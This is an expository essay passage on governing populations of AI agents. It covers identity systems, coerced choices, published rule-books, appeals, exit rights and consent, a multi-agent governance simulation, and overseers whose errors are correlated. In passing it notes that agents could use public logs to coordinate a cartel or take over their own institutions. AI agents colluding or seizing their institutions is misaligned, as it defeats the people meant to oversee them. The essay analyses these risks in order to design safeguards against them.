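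The report suggests tying every identity to an accountable person or company, having publishers sign their tools so that agents can check where the tools came from, and capping or resetting reputations that have grown too large. Somebody has to run each of these remedies. A body that issues identities, for example, can also refuse to issue them, and an agent without one may be unable to trade.

### Making the alternatives worse

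Refusing people an identity is one way of making their alternatives worse. An employer who wants somebody to work for them can offer better pay or make that person's alternatives worse. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky modeled the second method in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), with slavery and serfdom in mind. In their model, employers can spend money on force ("guns"), which lowers the value of whatever the worker could do instead.

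In a simplified example, a job produces goods worth 15 and takes effort that the worker values at 4. The worker's best alternative is worth 6, so the wage has to be at least 10. The employer can spend 2 points to reduce the value of that alternative from 6 to 1.

| | Without coercion | With coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's best alternative | 6 | 1 |
| Lowest wage the worker accepts | 10 | 5 |
| Employer's profit | 5 | 8 |
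| Worker's gain after effort | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 9 |

The worker rightly accepts the contract in both cases. The harm lies in how the employer worsened the worker's alternative beforehand, so someone who examined only the contract would miss it and see a voluntary exchange.

In the full model, the employer sees how the work turns out but not how hard the worker tried. If workers have good alternatives, the employer has to reward success. If they don't, it can punish failure instead, so extra effort costs the employer less and coerced workers work harder. Even so, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that coercion always lowers total welfare. They also find that a labor shortage can help or harm workers, and that it makes coercion worse if it raises the price of what workers produce by more than it improves their alternatives.

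Without using force, an online platform can make its users' alternatives worse by refusing to let agents take their reputations to other platforms. Reid and colleagues warn that systems for identifying agents are vulnerable to this kind of lock-in. People who came to depend on AI systems for work or supplies could also have to accept the terms they were offered because their alternatives were worse, with the AI system or its owner in the position of an employer.

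### Limits on the people who set the rules

Publishing the rules is the most obvious safeguard, since an enforcer who has to follow a published rule loses much of its discretion. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal in which AI agents write and review research. It has a public, machine-readable rule-book and a public log of activities and decisions. The regulator in the Cournot experiment also worked from a public rule-book. But a public rule can still be harmful. Everybody could see the rule about sending long reports, and it still made all ten agents worse off. Törnberg adds that openness can help agents coordinate in ways nobody authorised. For example, a public log of everyone's sales would be very useful to a cartel.

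Rules also need interpreting, so agents need a way to appeal. Suppose a judge wrongly condemns 10% of innocent agents. If a second judge makes mistakes at the same rate but independently, both judges will condemn only 1% of innocent agents. If the second judge repeats 80% of the first one's mistakes, both will condemn 8%. Two judges that run on the same language model could easily share that many mistakes. Törnberg therefore wants reviewers to come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models. He would also give authority to reviewers who have judged well in the past, though he concedes that this can favour conformity and give more power to those who already have it.

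Separating the people who write the rules from those who enforce them makes it harder to aim a rule at a particular victim. This protection can fail if the rule-writer still controls the enforcer's budget. In the solver–auditor game, a rule-writer could end all auditing without changing the rules on misbehaviour by cutting the auditor's reward for a catch from 10 points to 1, which is less than the auditor loses by checking. The rule-writer could then restore the reward whenever a rival was due for inspection.

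A right to leave protects agents without anyone having to judge whether the rules are fair, because bad rules drive members away. How much it protects them depends entirely on their alternatives, as the coerced worker shows. For the right to be worth much, agents must be able to take their records and earnings with them, and they must have somewhere to go that the party setting the rules doesn't control.

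The consent of the governed is a more demanding test. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, players voted on contracts and could refuse to sign, yet Claude averaged fewer points in the public goods game than it would have if everyone had defected. Agreement among members also doesn't protect outsiders, such as a cartel's customers. Someone who can copy AI agents can manufacture a majority. A ruler who trains the agents may also be able to train them to agree, so their votes are weak evidence that the ruler governs well.

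Törnberg argues that in all these arrangements, people should decide what a population of agents is for and which risks are acceptable. The agents can then work out how to achieve those aims. This addresses the worry that agents might take over their own institutions, but it leaves open which people decide. Törnberg says that whoever has this authority must be accountable to those it affects. His proposed experiments could compare how well agents keep to their aims under different rules, but he acknowledges that no experiment can establish whether the aims are legitimate.

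### Can a score capture autonomy?

A designer might hope to measure domination and penalise it. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026), de Curtò and de Zarzà try something like this in a simulation of 80 agents on a network. A language model writes campaigns to make the agents more cooperative, and the researchers add others that use fear or misleading claims. They compare three ways of choosing among the campaigns. One picks whichever is expected to increase cooperation most. Another first removes campaigns that break fixed rules. The full system also favours gentler campaigns and weakens the campaigns' effect on the agents.

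The researchers multiply cooperation by three other scores, each between 0 and 1, so a low score on any of them lowers the result.

| | No limits | Fixed rules only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.873 | 0.802 | 0.770 |
| Autonomy | 0.867 | 0.960 | 0.985 |
| Integrity of information | 0.959 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Fairness | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Combined score | 0.645 | 0.733 | 0.741 |

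The unlimited system chose a fear-based campaign every time. It produced the most cooperation but the lowest combined score, so the rate of cooperation alone is a poor way to judge a system.

The ranking depends heavily on the formulas, though. The simulated agents become more cooperative as their exposure to campaigns grows, and the researchers define autonomy as a number that falls with the same exposure, so more influence lowers autonomy by definition. The ranking also depends on which scores are multiplied. With only cooperation and autonomy, the fixed rules score highest, at 0.770, while the full system (0.758) and the unlimited system (0.757) are nearly tied.

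The score also measures how much influence somebody has used, whereas domination depends on how much they could use. If a ruler controlled every channel of communication but had not yet run a campaign, the formula would give the agents a perfect autonomy score. It would also give Pettit's slave a high score as long as the master stayed kind.

### Who watches the rule-setter?

Every safeguard above gives somebody a new power. An appeal judge can sell verdicts, and an identity office can blackmail applicants. Another watcher can oversee each of them, but the chain has to end somewhere, so it seems that the last watcher must simply be good.

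The chain can instead form a circle, in which each party watches some of the others. Boyd and Richerson's moralists do this by punishing agents that fail to punish. Nobody is at the top, and everyone has a selfish reason to do their part. But this arrangement can enforce the pointless reports as firmly as a useful rule. Incentives can keep a system of checks running, but the choice of what it should protect has to come from what at least some participants want.

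Limiting the designer's power still requires trusting somebody's values, but it can require much less trust than giving one person sole control. Suppose each of five independent overseers has a 10% chance of being corrupt, and that corrupt overseers back harmful rules and oppose good ones, while honest overseers do the opposite. A single overseer would approve a harmful rule 10% of the time. If a rule needs three of the five votes, a harmful one passes 0.9% of the time. Requiring all five votes lowers this to 0.001%, but a single corrupt overseer could then block a good rule, which would happen 41% of the time.

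These figures assume that the overseers are independent. If the five overseers are copies of one model, or officials who owe their jobs to the same person, they are likely to be corrupt together, and the chance that they approve a harmful rule stays close to 10% no matter how many of them vote.
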